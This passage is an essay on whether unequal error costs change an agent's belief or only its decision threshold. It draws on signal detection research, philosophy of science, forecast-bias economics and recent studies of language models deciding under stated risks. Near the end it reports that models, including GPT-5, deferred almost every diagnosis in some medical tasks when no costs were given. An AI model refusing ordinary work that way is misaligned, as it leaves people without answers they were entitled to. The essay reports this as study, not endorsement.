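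Witt and colleagues wrote the paper because psychologists kept treating a change in c as proof of a change in strategy. One of their examples is the stream-bounce effect, in which two objects move through each other on a screen and people more often report a bounce if a sound plays as the objects meet. In 2012, Grove and colleagues found that the sound changed c but not d', and concluded that it affected decisions, not perception. Witt and colleagues objected that a change in perception would have given the same result.

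A single flash can look like two when two beeps accompany it, and other experiments provide convincing evidence that people really see the second flash. Yet Witt and colleagues used published accuracy scores to compare trials with two beeps to trials with one, and found that d' was almost the same (about 0.73 and 0.83) while the criterion was very different.

They allow one exception. If half of the trials contain no signal, a change in perception may affect only the trials with a signal, which moves one curve without the other and changes d'. *Sensitivity and Bias in the Resolution of Stream-Bounce Stimuli* reports a new stream-bounce experiment of this type, in which people listened for a weak tone in noise while they watched the moving objects. People mostly reported a bounce when they thought they had heard a tone, whether or not one had played, and mostly reported no bounce when they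 thought they had not. According to the paper, this supports Grove's original conclusion, but the support comes from new data, so the objection to the old data stands.

The exception is of little use to the bank. Unlike a blank trial, an honest payment has an amount, a time and a recipient, and an agent primed to expect fraud can find all of them suspicious.

### What a second measurement can add

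The agent's choices show only the total shift, but the bank wants to know how much of it came from belief and how much from the threshold. *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts* makes the same point about animal experiments, where one choice curve cannot separate a perceptual bias from a decision bias. Comparing two conditions can separate them if the experimenter knows how the biases in the two conditions are related, for instance because the rewards give the animal no reason to change its criterion. When the costs have changed, the bank cannot assume that the agent had no reason to move its threshold. It needs a measurement that responds to the agent's belief but not to its threshold for blocking.

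The obvious way to tell the two apart is to ask the agent for its credence separately from its decision. An agent that moved its threshold should report 30%, while one that moved its belief should report 79%. A language model will give a probability when asked, but only experiments can show whether that probability stays the same when the costs change.

A bet can test the agent's belief without relying on what the agent says. The bank lets the agent choose between a small prize if the payment turns out to be fraudulent and a lottery, such as a draw from 100 numbered balls, that gives the same prize with a known probability. Since the prizes are equal, only the probabilities matter. The threshold-mover should prefer the bet on the payment until the lottery offers more than a 30% chance of winning, and the belief-mover until it offers more than 79%.

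In many animal experiments, the animal can skip a hard judgement and take a small, certain reward. Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, point out that such methods cannot measure confidence independently of reward. The wager is itself a decision with its own threshold. If one answer brings a larger reward, an animal that wants that reward will gamble on the answer even when it has little confidence in it. Locke and colleagues instead suggest a method from Lebreton and colleagues (2018). People state their probability of being right, and the experimenter then pays them either for their answer or through a lottery, under rules that reward an accurate probability most.

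Even a well-designed bet can mismeasure an agent's belief if the agent already has something at stake. An agent that will lose nine units from a missed fraud might bet on fraud to insure against that loss. Qiao notes a similar problem in the urn experiment. Risk-averse students who would already earn more from Urn X had a reason to understate its probability, so that they would win something if the urn was Y. This would have made the measured effect too small.

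The bank could also test the agent on a second decision about the same fact but with different costs, such as whether to freeze the customer's account, where the two agents differ. This works only if the agent uses the same belief for both decisions. An agent that always acts at 50% could instead adjust its belief to the costs of each decision. It would put the chance of fraud at 79% when deciding whether to block the payment, and at 12.5% when deciding whether to freeze the account. It would then leave the account open, as the threshold-mover does, and it could match the threshold-mover on any number of separate decisions. The bank can ask for both decisions in a single answer, but that does not guarantee that the agent will use a single belief.

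Asking the agent to rank payments does not help distinguish a moved threshold from a uniform shift in belief. If the agent has to pick the fraud from a pair, it compares L₁ + k with L₂ + k, and k cancels. With a d' of 2, an agent that moved its threshold and one that moved its beliefs both choose correctly 92% of the time. Ranking can show whether higher costs have made the agent worse at telling frauds from honest payments, but a uniform shift never has that effect.

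### Drawing the line instead of judging it

A second measurement has separated the two explanations in people. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, showed people a line and then asked them either to say whether it was longer or shorter than a reference line or to reproduce its length. Participants learned which task they had to do only after the line had disappeared. The researchers biased the answers by adding Müller-Lyer arrowheads, showing more lines of one kind, or punishing one kind of mistake more heavily.

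The arrowheads, the punishments and the uneven mix of lines all changed the criterion. The punishments changed it most, by 1.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.67 for the arrowheads. The arrowheads also shifted the reproduced lengths, by 1.29 standard deviations, but the punishments and the uneven mix had almost no effect on them. The punishments therefore changed people's answers, apparently without changing how long the lines looked.

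How long a line looks differs from a person's credence that it is long. Someone who knows that three-quarters of the lines are long *should* give "long" a higher probability, even though the line looks no different. The uneven mix did not change the lengths people reproduced, so reproduction seems to capture the evidence but not the prior. Payoffs could still distort a person's credence without changing how the lines look.

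The decision can also contaminate the second measurement. In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026) asked people on some trials to say whether a faint striped patch appeared and on others to reproduce its contrast. When a miss was penalized five times as heavily as a false alarm, the average reproduced contrast went up for absent and very faint patches, as if people were seeing more. Nearly all the increase came from people setting the contrast to zero less often. When they set it above zero, they set it no higher than before. They seem to have first decided, without reporting it, whether a patch was there, and the penalty seems to have affected that decision.

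Increasing the share of trials with patches had a similar effect, which disappeared when the researchers removed the detection task. They could not repeat this check for the penalties, because without a detection task there were no misses to punish.

### Whether confidence follows payoffs

Confidence is closer to credence, because it should reflect both the evidence and the base rate but not the reward for a correct answer. Locke and colleagues tested this with ten people, three of them co-authors. On each trial, a striped patch tilted slightly left or right appeared for 70 milliseconds. The person said which way it tilted and whether their confidence was high or low. They earned points for correct answers but none for their confidence ratings.

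Across seven sessions of 700 trials, the researchers changed the share of right-tilted patches (25%, 50% or 75%) and the points for correct "right" and "left" answers (4 and 2, 3 and 3, or 2 and 4). They told participants the share and the points before each session. In two sessions, the rarer tilt earned more points.

When "right" earns four points and "left" earns two, the best policy is to answer "right" whenever its probability is above one-third. Suppose the evidence puts it at 40%. An ideal observer says "right" with low confidence, since the answer is probably wrong. An observer who lets the payoffs affect their confidence treats a one-third probability as even odds. This adds ln 2 to the log-odds, making them as confident as someone who gives "right" a 57% chance. This is the belief-mover's mistake, and the experiment can detect it because it measures both choice and confidence.

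None of the ten behaved like the ideal observer. One came close, ignoring the payoffs when judging confidence but adjusting too little for the base rates. Some of the others wrongly let the payoffs, as well as the base rates, affect their confidence, and a statistical comparison of the models favoured this pattern overall. The rest kept the same standard of confidence throughout, so they correctly ignored the payoffs but failed to adjust for the base rates.

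Ten people are too few to show how common each mistake is. Locke and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may have misunderstood the instructions and rated how much they expected to win, not how likely they were to be right. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, looked for the same effect with the line task in two experiments with 204 people in total. Each person faced only one of the three kinds of bias, and in the payoff group the penalty for one mistake was five times the penalty for the other. Payoffs again affected confidence, although they don't indicate whether an answer is correct.

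In all of these experiments, people rated their confidence along with a choice or just after it, so the effect of payoffs on their ratings has two possible explanations. The payoffs may have changed how probable people thought each answer was, or people may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice. Asking for a rating without a choice would help to separate these. A rating that stays the same when payoffs change is not conclusive either, because some people also ignored the base rates, which should have changed their beliefs. If the bank's agent gives a probability of 30% at every cost ratio, the bank should also tell it that the share of frauds has changed and check that its answer changes.

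## The view that beliefs and stakes cannot be fully separated

The signal-detection view and the objection to it both assume that the payment agent has a credence separate from the costs, but they differ over which measurements reveal it. Some philosophers and economists doubt this assumption. They argue that stating a probability already involves weighing the cost of being wrong, that forecasts and bets reveal beliefs only to someone who knows what the forecaster stood to lose, or that the stakes help determine what a person may believe. If they are right, the bank may have no 30% figure independent of the costs to compare with the agent's later answers.

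### Accepting a claim and reporting a probability

Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory should require more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Before the first atomic explosion, the Manhattan Project's scientists had to accept the hypothesis that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and Rudner wondered how high a probability they had demanded.

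So far, Rudner's scientist moves only a decision threshold, because accepting a hypothesis is an action and its threshold depends on the error costs. Rudner anticipated the objection that the scientist could avoid this problem by reporting a probability and letting other people decide whether to accept the hypothesis. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting any hypothesis involves a judgement about costs. On this argument, the agent's 30% already reflects error costs, as does every reference belief.

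Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it 99% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate a child might reasonably demand 99.9%, while a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey might settle for 90%. Accepting the batch would give the doctor the wrong answer, and rejecting it, as the strictest standard requires, would give the vet the wrong answer. If the scientist reports the 99% probability instead, each can apply their own standard. Jeffrey answered the regress objection by saying that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either.

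That answer is brief, and Jeffrey admitted that Rudner's objection was weighty, because nobody had a satisfactory theory of how probable a body of evidence makes a hypothesis. But the regress arises only if having a credence of 30% is the same as accepting the statement "my credence is 30%", and the two are different. A gambler can take and refuse bets exactly as someone with a 30% credence would, without having formed an opinion about their own credence. Rudner's argument doesn't show that merely having a credence requires a judgement about costs.

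Reporting one is an action, and it does have costs, but they need not be the costs of the decision that follows. Suppose the bank scores each report r with a penalty of (1 − r)² if the payment is fraudulent and r² if it is honest. An agent with credence p expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

which is lowest when r = p. At a credence of 30%, reporting 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21 and reporting 79% has one of 0.45. The cost of a missed fraud does not appear in the formula, so a new insurer gives the agent no reason to change its report.

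Rudner's argument is stronger when the agent cannot report an exact number. Suppose it can only label a payment "low risk" or "high risk", and the bank lets through everything labelled low. The agent then has to decide which label suits a 12% chance of fraud, and the error costs bear on that choice. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends its conclusion in a similar way, based on the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. How much this matters depends on how coarse the scale is. An agent that rounds to the nearest ten percentage points can move a report by at most five points, so rounding could not turn 30% into 79%.

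Costs might also have an earlier influence, when an agent chooses a rule for turning evidence into probabilities. Jeffrey notes that Rudolf Carnap, who tried to make this a matter of logic, still described the choice among possible rules as a practical one. But if the agent chose its rule before the bank changed insurer and has kept it since, the rule cannot explain why the agent's credence is different now.

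Some decision rules, however, leave an agent with no belief that is separate from the costs. Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is meant for people who cannot assign prior probabilities to the hypotheses, selects the policy whose worst expected loss is smallest. As Jeffrey explains, Wald proved that under weak conditions this is also the best policy for someone who holds one particular prior, the least favourable one, and that prior depends on the losses. Suppose the payment agent had a d' of 2 but did not know what share of payments were fraudulent. With equal costs, minimax would make it act as if half of them were. With costs of nine to one, it would act as if 32% were, though it had learned nothing about the payments. Jeffrey objected that the rule treats nature as an opponent who knows what each of us wants and works against it. The bank can avoid the problem by telling the agent what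 share of payments are fraudulent.

### Forecasts that are biased on purpose

Economists have a more practical reason for doubting that a stated number reveals a belief. Suppose a shop's forecaster has a normally distributed belief about next month's sales, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The shop loses three for each unit the forecast is too low and one for each unit it is too high.

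Imagine raising the forecast in tiny steps. A step saves three per unit if sales turn out to be above the forecast and wastes one per unit if they turn out to be below it. This is the payment decision again, with a threshold of 1/(1 + 3), so the forecaster should keep going as long as there is more than a 25% chance that sales will exceed the forecast. In general, if F(f) is the probability that the outcome falls below f, the best forecast f* satisfies

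F(f*) = cunder / (cunder + cover)

where cunder and cover are the costs per unit of predicting too low and too high. Here the right-hand side is 0.75. The point with three-quarters of a normal distribution below it lies 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, so the best forecast is 100 + 6.7, or 106.7. It has an expected cost of 12.7, compared with 16.0 for a forecast of 100.

Clive Granger studied forecasts of this kind in the 1960s. Someone who assumes that the forecaster was trying to predict average sales will find the forecasts 6.7 units too high and may call the forecaster irrational. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that the usual tests of rational forecasting make this assumption, so they cannot distinguish a forecaster who uses information badly from one who faces unequal losses. The two effects can also cancel out, so that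 a forecaster who uses information badly passes the test.

Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, asked which losses would make a given series of forecasts rational. If costs are proportional to the size of the error and 75% of outcomes fall below the forecasts, under-prediction must cost three times as much as over-prediction. Empirical studies more often use squared errors, weighted by α when the forecast was too low and 1 − α when it was too high. The simplest estimate of α is the share of total absolute error that comes from forecasts that were too high. A value of 0.8 means that under-prediction costs four times as much.

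Almost any average bias is consistent with some value of α, so to detect misused information the method also requires a single α to account for the errors whatever the forecaster knew at the time. Suppose that 90% of outcomes fall below the forecasts made after a good quarter, but only 60% fall below those made after a bad one. If costs are proportional to the size of the error, the first figure implies a cost ratio of nine to one and the second a ratio of three to two. No single ratio fits both, so if the forecaster's costs were the same throughout, the forecaster misused what the last quarter showed.

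Elliott and colleagues applied the test to 108 professional forecasters of US output growth, 90 of whom had predicted too little growth on average. A standard test for bias, which assumes equal losses, rejected rationality for 29 of them at the 5% level. When unequal losses were allowed, most versions of the new test rejected it about as often as expected by chance, and some never did. The inequality did not have to be large, as most estimates of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5. A value of 0.4 means that the loss from predicting too much growth is one and a half times the loss from predicting too little. But each forecaster had made few forecasts, and Elliott and colleagues warn that the test would probably miss much irrationality in such small samples.

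The best-known application is to the Federal Reserve. Capistrán (2008), in *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, found that the Fed's staff predicted too little inflation from 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and too much from then until 1998. Capistrán Carmona (2005), in *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, the working paper behind that article, put the later bias at about half a percentage point, so a forecast of 3% typically preceded inflation of about 2.5%. Under-prediction was estimated to cost a third as much as over-prediction before Volcker and four times as much afterwards. Given those costs, the forecasts passed the test of rationality in both periods. If this is right, the published forecasts were never what the Fed expected inflation to be, and a reader has to remove the bias to recover what it did expect.

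Other economists have reached different estimates from Federal Reserve forecasts. Caunedo, DiCecio and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetry, Complementarities, and State Dependence in Federal Reserve Forecasts*, let the cost of an error about one variable depend on the errors about others. The inflation forecasts then looked symmetric from the start of the Great Moderation, the calmer period that began in the 1980s. The estimated costs therefore depend partly on the form the economist assumes for them. A more flexible form also makes the test of rationality easier to pass. When Wang and Lee (2014) let the inequality between costs vary over time, they failed to reject rationality in nearly every period. According to *Testable implications of forecast optimality*, economists can assume less about the losses if they assume more about the process that generates the outcomes, but they cannot avoid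 assumptions altogether.

The best reply is that a forecast is an action. The shop's forecaster announces 106.7 but still believes that sales will average 100, and would say so if asked for the whole distribution. Capistrán Carmona agrees that people with different losses who use the same forecast need the distribution. Jeffrey gives the same answer in the case of the doctor and the vet.

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks for both a single prediction and a set of probabilities, so economists can compare them. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* found that the single predictions tend to be more optimistic than the same forecasters' distributions, and recommended that surveys stop asking for single predictions. *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited* (Clements, 2025) extended the comparison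 to surveys from 1981 to 2019. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of growth between 2% and 3%, 30% between 3% and 4%, and 20% between 4% and 5%, the mean must lie between 2.7% and 3.7%, and a single prediction outside that range is inconsistent with it. At the longest horizon, more than a fifth of the pairs were inconsistent.

Clements reports that unequal losses do not explain the mismatches, and the direction of the mismatches also fits that explanation poorly. The losses that Elliott and colleagues estimated should push growth predictions below the forecasters' own means, but most of the mismatched predictions were above them. However, Clements studied real growth, while Elliott and colleagues studied mainly nominal growth. Comparing predictions with ranges can also miss a small bias, because a prediction half a point from the true mean will often still fall within a range one point wide.

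A distribution is no safer than a single number if the forecaster has a reason to distort it. Suppose the bank penalises reports that are too low on frauds nine times as heavily as reports that are too high on honest payments. The expected penalty becomes 9p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², and the best report is

r = 9p / (9p + 1 − p)

An agent with a credence of 30% would report 79%, the same number the belief-mover would give. The agent's belief has not changed, but the agent has a reason to overstate it. So when the bank asks for a probability, it should score errors in both directions equally and keep that score separate from the losses on the payment.

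### Bets on a prize whose value changes

Having the agent choose between a bet on fraud and a lottery for the same prize is meant to measure its belief without relying on what it says. This method assumes that the prize is worth as much to the agent if the payment is fraudulent as if it is honest.

In a 1971 letter to Leonard Savage, whose theory derives probabilities from choices, the economist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man might prefer a bet that pays $100 if she survives to one that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, even if he thinks her chances are no better than even, because the money would mean little to him without her. Someone who inferred his beliefs from his bets would wrongly conclude that he thinks she is more likely to survive than to die.

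Write vF for the value of the prize to the agent if the payment is fraudulent and vH for its value if the payment is honest. The bet on fraud is worth p × vF. A lottery with probability q is worth q × [p × vF + (1 − p) × vH], because the agent may win it in either case. At the point of indifference,

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × vF/vH

An agent whose credence in fraud is 30% may value the prize nine times as much when there is fraud, perhaps because it would help make up for a heavy loss. The agent would then be indifferent between winning the prize if there is fraud and having a 79% chance of winning it whether or not there is fraud. The bank would mistake it for an agent whose belief had moved.

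Offering more bets does not help, because each choice depends only on the product of a probability and a value.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Ratio of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence 30%, prize worth 9 if fraudulent and 1 if honest | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 3.86 |
| Credence 79.4%, prize worth 1 either way | 0.794 | 0.206 | 3.86 |

Savage's theory gives a unique probability only because it treats a prize as equally valuable in every state of the world. Edi Karni and other economists have stressed that this is a convention that choices among bets can't confirm.

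Economists have also looked for ways to do without the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state. Jacques Drèze considered agents who can influence which state comes about. An observer can learn something about how bad a fire would be for someone from how hard they work to prevent it, but not from their bet on the fire. Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed adding choices made under hypothetical probabilities. The bank could tell the agent to suppose that exactly half of a group of payments are fraudulent and offer it the same bet on one of them. If the agent is now indifferent at 90%, the prize must be worth nine times as much to it when the payment is fraudulent as when it is not. Dividing the odds of 3.86 from the real payment by nine gives odds of 0.43, or a credence of 30%.

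The hypothetical choice helps only if the agent treats the stated 50% as 50%. An agent whose beliefs have moved by adding 2.20 to the log-odds of everything will treat 50% as 90%, and it will also be indifferent at 90%. The calculation then gives 30% for an agent that believes 79%. Some economists object more generally that hypothetical choices are not evidence of what anyone prefers.

It seems right to treat betting odds as Jeffrey did, like a column of mercury that is a good sign of temperature within a certain range but has to be replaced by a different thermometer outside it. Jeffrey was concerned with the size of a bet, since a person who would happily risk $1 at given odds may refuse to risk $1,000, but the same approach works for a prize whose value varies. The bank can choose a prize unrelated to fraud losses, such as points in a separate task, and check whether bets, hypothetical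 choices and stated probabilities agree. No set of choices will prove that the values are equal, but an explanation that needs different values for each test becomes hard to believe.

### Whether stakes change what one may believe

The arguments so far concern how an observer could find out what an agent believes. Some philosophers hold that the stakes also affect what it is rational to believe, or what a person knows, a view called pragmatic encroachment.

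Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath discuss two travellers who have equally good testimony that a train stops at Foxboro. Little depends on this for the first traveller, but the second must get there or lose a career. Fantl and McGrath argue that if you know something, it is rational to act on it. It isn't rational for the second traveller to board without checking, so they conclude that this traveller doesn't know the train stops there, though the first may. Jason Stanley defends a similar view in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005).

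Their opponents reply that the second traveller may know where the train stops and should still check, because even a small chance of error matters when the stakes are high. Suppose both travellers are 95% confident and checking costs one unit. Relying on the testimony is better if being wrong would cost less than 20 units. If the second traveller would lose more than that, they should check, whether or not we say they know where the train stops.

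The outcome of this argument hardly matters to the bank, because both travellers can remain 95% confident either way. Brian Weatherson has defended a view of this kind, on which the choices people face affect whether their credence amounts to an outright belief but not the credence itself. The threshold for outright belief then works like Rudner's threshold for acceptance. Such views do affect how the bank should word its questions. If it asks "Do you believe this payment is fraudulent?", a rational agent might answer no before the change of insurer and yes after it. If it asks for a probability, the knowledge and outright-belief versions of the view give the agent no reason to change its answer.

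A stake-driven change of credence would be rational only if the right degree of confidence itself depended on the stakes. In *Stakes and Beliefs* (2010), Brad Armendt explored the idea that the strength of a belief might vary with what the believer takes to depend on its truth. Most accounts of credence assume that the strength of a belief doesn't vary in this way. Armendt's idea differs from Pascal's wager, where the reward comes from having the belief.

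One reason for that assumption is that an agent whose credence depended on the size of a bet could accept a set of bets that guaranteed a loss. Suppose its credence in fraud is 79% when 100 units are at stake and 30% when one unit is. It will pay 79 units for a ticket that pays 100 if the payment is fraudulent. It will also sell, for 0.30 units each, 100 tickets that each pay one unit if the same payment is fraudulent. The payouts cancel, so it loses 49 units whether or not there is fraud. A defender of stake-dependent credence can answer that 100 small tickets add up to a large stake, so the agent's credence should rise as it sells them. That would prevent this loss, but it does not give the agent any reason to think fraud more likely.

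A more promising argument starts from Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what they know. If higher stakes can take away knowledge, they can also take away evidence, and credence should change with it. Suppose the payment agent's 30% credence in fraud depends partly on knowing that the customer confirmed the payment by phone, and that such calls are three times as common for honest payments as for frauds. If a missed fraud becomes so costly that the agent no longer counts as knowing about the call, and nothing replaces that evidence, its credence should rise to 56%.

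But the agent still knows that its records contain a note of the call, and that knowledge replaces it. If such notes are three times as common for honest payments as for fraudulent ones, the chance of fraud is 30% whatever the stakes. Higher stakes may be a good reason to ring the customer again, and the answer might then change the agent's credence, but only because it is new evidence.

Even if the argument from lost knowledge is accepted, the agent's credence in fraud should change differently for different payments. Losing the phone call as evidence would raise it, losing a report that the card was stolen would lower it, and it would stay the same for a payment whose evidence was beyond doubt. The argument therefore could not justify adding the same 2.20 to the log-odds of every payment.

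## Do language models move their threshold by the right amount?

The bank's stated costs determine how far the agent's choices should shift. At nine-to-one costs, they should shift by 2.20 in log-odds, and the bank can measure the actual shift without knowing whether a belief or a threshold produced it. People usually shift too little, which provides a benchmark for language models.

### How far people move

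*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* compared people's criteria with the criteria that would have earned them the most, in two conditions that changed their expectations (207 and 197 people) and two that changed their rewards (210 and 211 people). In all four, people moved their criterion significantly, but not as far as the best position.

People move their threshold too little even when their evidence is almost worthless. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* reports an experiment with an average hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 49%, or a d' of 0.146. With a d' that low and nine-to-one costs, the best threshold would lie 15 standard deviations from neutral, so people should ignore their memory and always give the safer answer. The participants did move their threshold, both in a task with payoffs and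 in others, but they kept making the costly error. Feedback after every trial seemed to reduce these errors but not eliminate them.

One explanation is that stopping short adds very little to losses. At nine-to-one costs, moving the criterion the full distance cuts the payment agent's losses from 79 units per hundred payments to 35. Moving it halfway cuts them to 44, and moving it three-quarters of the way cuts them to 37. Three-quarters of the shift therefore achieves 96% of the available saving, and someone who learns from their winnings would hardly notice the rest.

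Psychologists have often found that people adjust less to payoffs than to base rates, which this explanation doesn't predict. Todd Maddox and Corey Bohil proposed that people trade off earning rewards against being right. The two goals conflict only when the payoffs are unequal. If 90% of payments were fraudulent and both errors cost the same, the best criterion would again be −1.10, and moving there would raise the agent's share of correct decisions from 84% to 93%. Making the same move in response to nine-to-one costs lowers that share from 84% to 72%. So a person who dislikes being wrong will make the whole move in the first case but only part of it in the second.

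People may also overestimate the strength of their own evidence. An agent with a d' of 2 that believed its d' was 3 would move its criterion only to −0.73. *Reward Sensitivity and Noise Contribute to Negative Affective Bias* tested two other possible sources of undershooting: how people respond to reward feedback and how risk-averse they are in a gambling task.

Not all of these explanations apply to language models. A model that judges each case in a new conversation gets no information about its winnings, so it can't stop adjusting its threshold too early because they have levelled off. But developers often train models by rewarding correct answers, which could give a model something like a preference for being right.

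### A shift in the right direction

In *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) ran the signal-detection test on three models: GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning switched off, and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three separate tasks, the models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" was missing. Each sentence went into a new conversation. Each estimate used 20,000 sentences in the sentiment task and 10,000 in the other two.

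The prompt either mentioned no risk or described one of the two answers as high-risk. The table shows each model's criterion on each task with the risk on the first answer, with no stated risk, and with the risk on the second answer. A negative criterion means the model leaned towards the second answer.

| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | −0.63, 0.25, 0.93 | 0.14, 0.21, 0.31 | 0.14, 0.39, 0.70 |
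| Speech or writing | −1.21, −0.13, 1.00 | −0.43, 0.05, 0.23 | −0.27, 0.17, 0.15 |
| Missing "the" | −1.43, −0.03, 0.77 | 0.39, 0.36, 0.83 | 0.12, 0.21, 0.57 |

GPT-5 shifted its criterion away from the risky answer every time. The criterion was below −0.6 whenever the first answer was risky and above 0.6 whenever the second was. It differed by 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations between those two conditions, compared with 0.2 to 0.7 for the other models. DeepSeek and Mistral usually shifted in the right direction too, but each had one comparison with no significant shift, and three of their other shifts were too small to be clearly important in practice. GPT-5 reasoned before answering and DeepSeek did not, so the gap between them may have more to do with reasoning than with the models.

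The experiment tests the direction of the shift but mostly can't test its size, because Servajean and Servajean report no cost ratio. They measured each model's d' in a separate experiment, where GPT-5 had a d' of 3.24 on the sentiment task. If both answers are equally common, multiplying d' by the criterion gives the log of the cost ratio for which that criterion is best. GPT-5's two risky-answer criteria in the sentiment task would then be best for cost ratios of about 8 to 1 and 20 to 1. GPT-5 therefore moved its threshold too little if "high risk" means 100 to 1, and too far if it means 3 to 1.

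The right size for a threshold move can't be determined unless the costs of both errors are known, so Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues ask the model in some of their prompts to check whether either cost is missing before it decides.

In one task, however, the smaller shifts look too small at any cost ratio. Servajean and Servajean deleted "the" from half of the sentences. If a model treats the two possibilities as equally likely, any extra cost on the first answer should push its criterion below zero. DeepSeek's stayed at 0.39 and Mistral's at 0.12, so both still leaned towards the answer the prompt had marked as risky. The paper does not describe the prompts as giving a base rate, so a model that thought more or fewer than half of the sentences had a missing word might have had a reason to lean one way.

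Sensitivity (d') was mostly stable across risk conditions. Of 27 comparisons, 19 showed no significant difference and four showed a significant difference too small to be clearly important. The other four showed a real change. For GPT-5, d' differed by 18% in the speech-or-writing task between no stated risk and a risk on the second answer. In the missing-word task, it differed by 41% between no stated risk and a risk on the first answer, and by 37% between the two risk conditions. For DeepSeek, it differed by 13% in the speech-or-writing task between the two risk conditions. Such changes make the criterion harder to interpret, whether or not they mean that the risk distorted the models' judgement.

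Where d' had changed, Servajean and Servajean divided the criterion by d' and found the same pattern of shifts. This is a reasonable check on the direction of the shifts, but the criterion multiplied by d' is a better measure of their size, because an agent with weaker evidence should move its criterion further for the same costs.

### Penalties that made almost no difference

When the prompt gives exact penalties, undershooting can be measured, and in one experiment it was almost total. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer or skip exam questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and a skipped question scored zero. Answering is worthwhile when the model's confidence c satisfies

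c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

The payment formula applies here too. Answering is the action, a wrong answer loses λ points, and skipping a question the model would have got right forgoes one point. The threshold for answering is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek-V3.2 (with and without reasoning), kept answering almost everything, even at a penalty of 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% when the penalty was 10 or more, far below the 91% it needed to justify answering. Its choices matched its stated confidence in only 26% of cases, compared with 12% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer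 changed very little.

The confidence figures were useful. If a program had applied the correct threshold to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence, the average loss, scaled to the size of the penalty, would have fallen from 0.54 to 0.09. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's real confidence may differ from what it states and may fit its choices better. But to justify those choices at a penalty of 100, a model would have to be 99% sure of its answer to nearly every question on a very hard exam. It seems more likely that the model's threshold hardly moves.

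Wang and colleagues think current training methods or leaderboards may be responsible. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers gives developers no reason to teach a model to skip questions. This explanation resembles the one Maddox and Bohil give for people, except that the model's preference for being right would come from training.

### Working out a cost ratio from choices

Results on medical diagnosis are more mixed. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had the condition and, separately, for a diagnosis. They then worked out which error costs would best explain the diagnoses.

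The method is easiest to see with two actions. If the payment agent usually blocks payments that it rates above 10% and passes those it rates below 10%, it behaves as if a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a wrongful block. Real choices are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers used a standard economic model in which the probability of an action falls smoothly as its expected cost rises:

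P(block) = 1 / (1 + exp[(1 − p) × cFP − p × cFN])

At costs of 1 and 9, the model predicts that the agent blocks a 10% payment half of the time and a 30% payment 88% of the time. At costs of 10 and 90, the agent would block the 30% payment almost every time but would still block the 10% payment half of the time. The ratio of the costs therefore sets the threshold, and their size describes how consistently the agent applies it. The researchers used the costs that made the observed choices most probable and reported their ratios.

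Their models could also defer. Suppose both errors cost the payment agent one unit and referring a payment to a human costs 0.2. It should pass anything below 20%, block anything above 80% and refer the rest. A wider referral range implies that the agent treats referring as less costly. In some of the medical tasks, the models, including GPT-5, deferred almost every time instead of giving a diagnosis when the prompt gave no costs, as if deferring had almost no cost. The other group of models almost never declined to answer an exam question. A model's habits in a particular subject may matter as much as its general willingness to act.

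Yamin, Tang and colleagues then put explicit costs in the prompt and measured how far the implied ratio moved, on a logarithmic scale. If the target is 9, a model that moves from an implied ratio of 1 to 3 has covered half the distance. They counted a shift of 80% to 120% of that distance as on target. In this example, implied ratios from about 5.8 to 14 would qualify, or thresholds from about 15% down to 7%.

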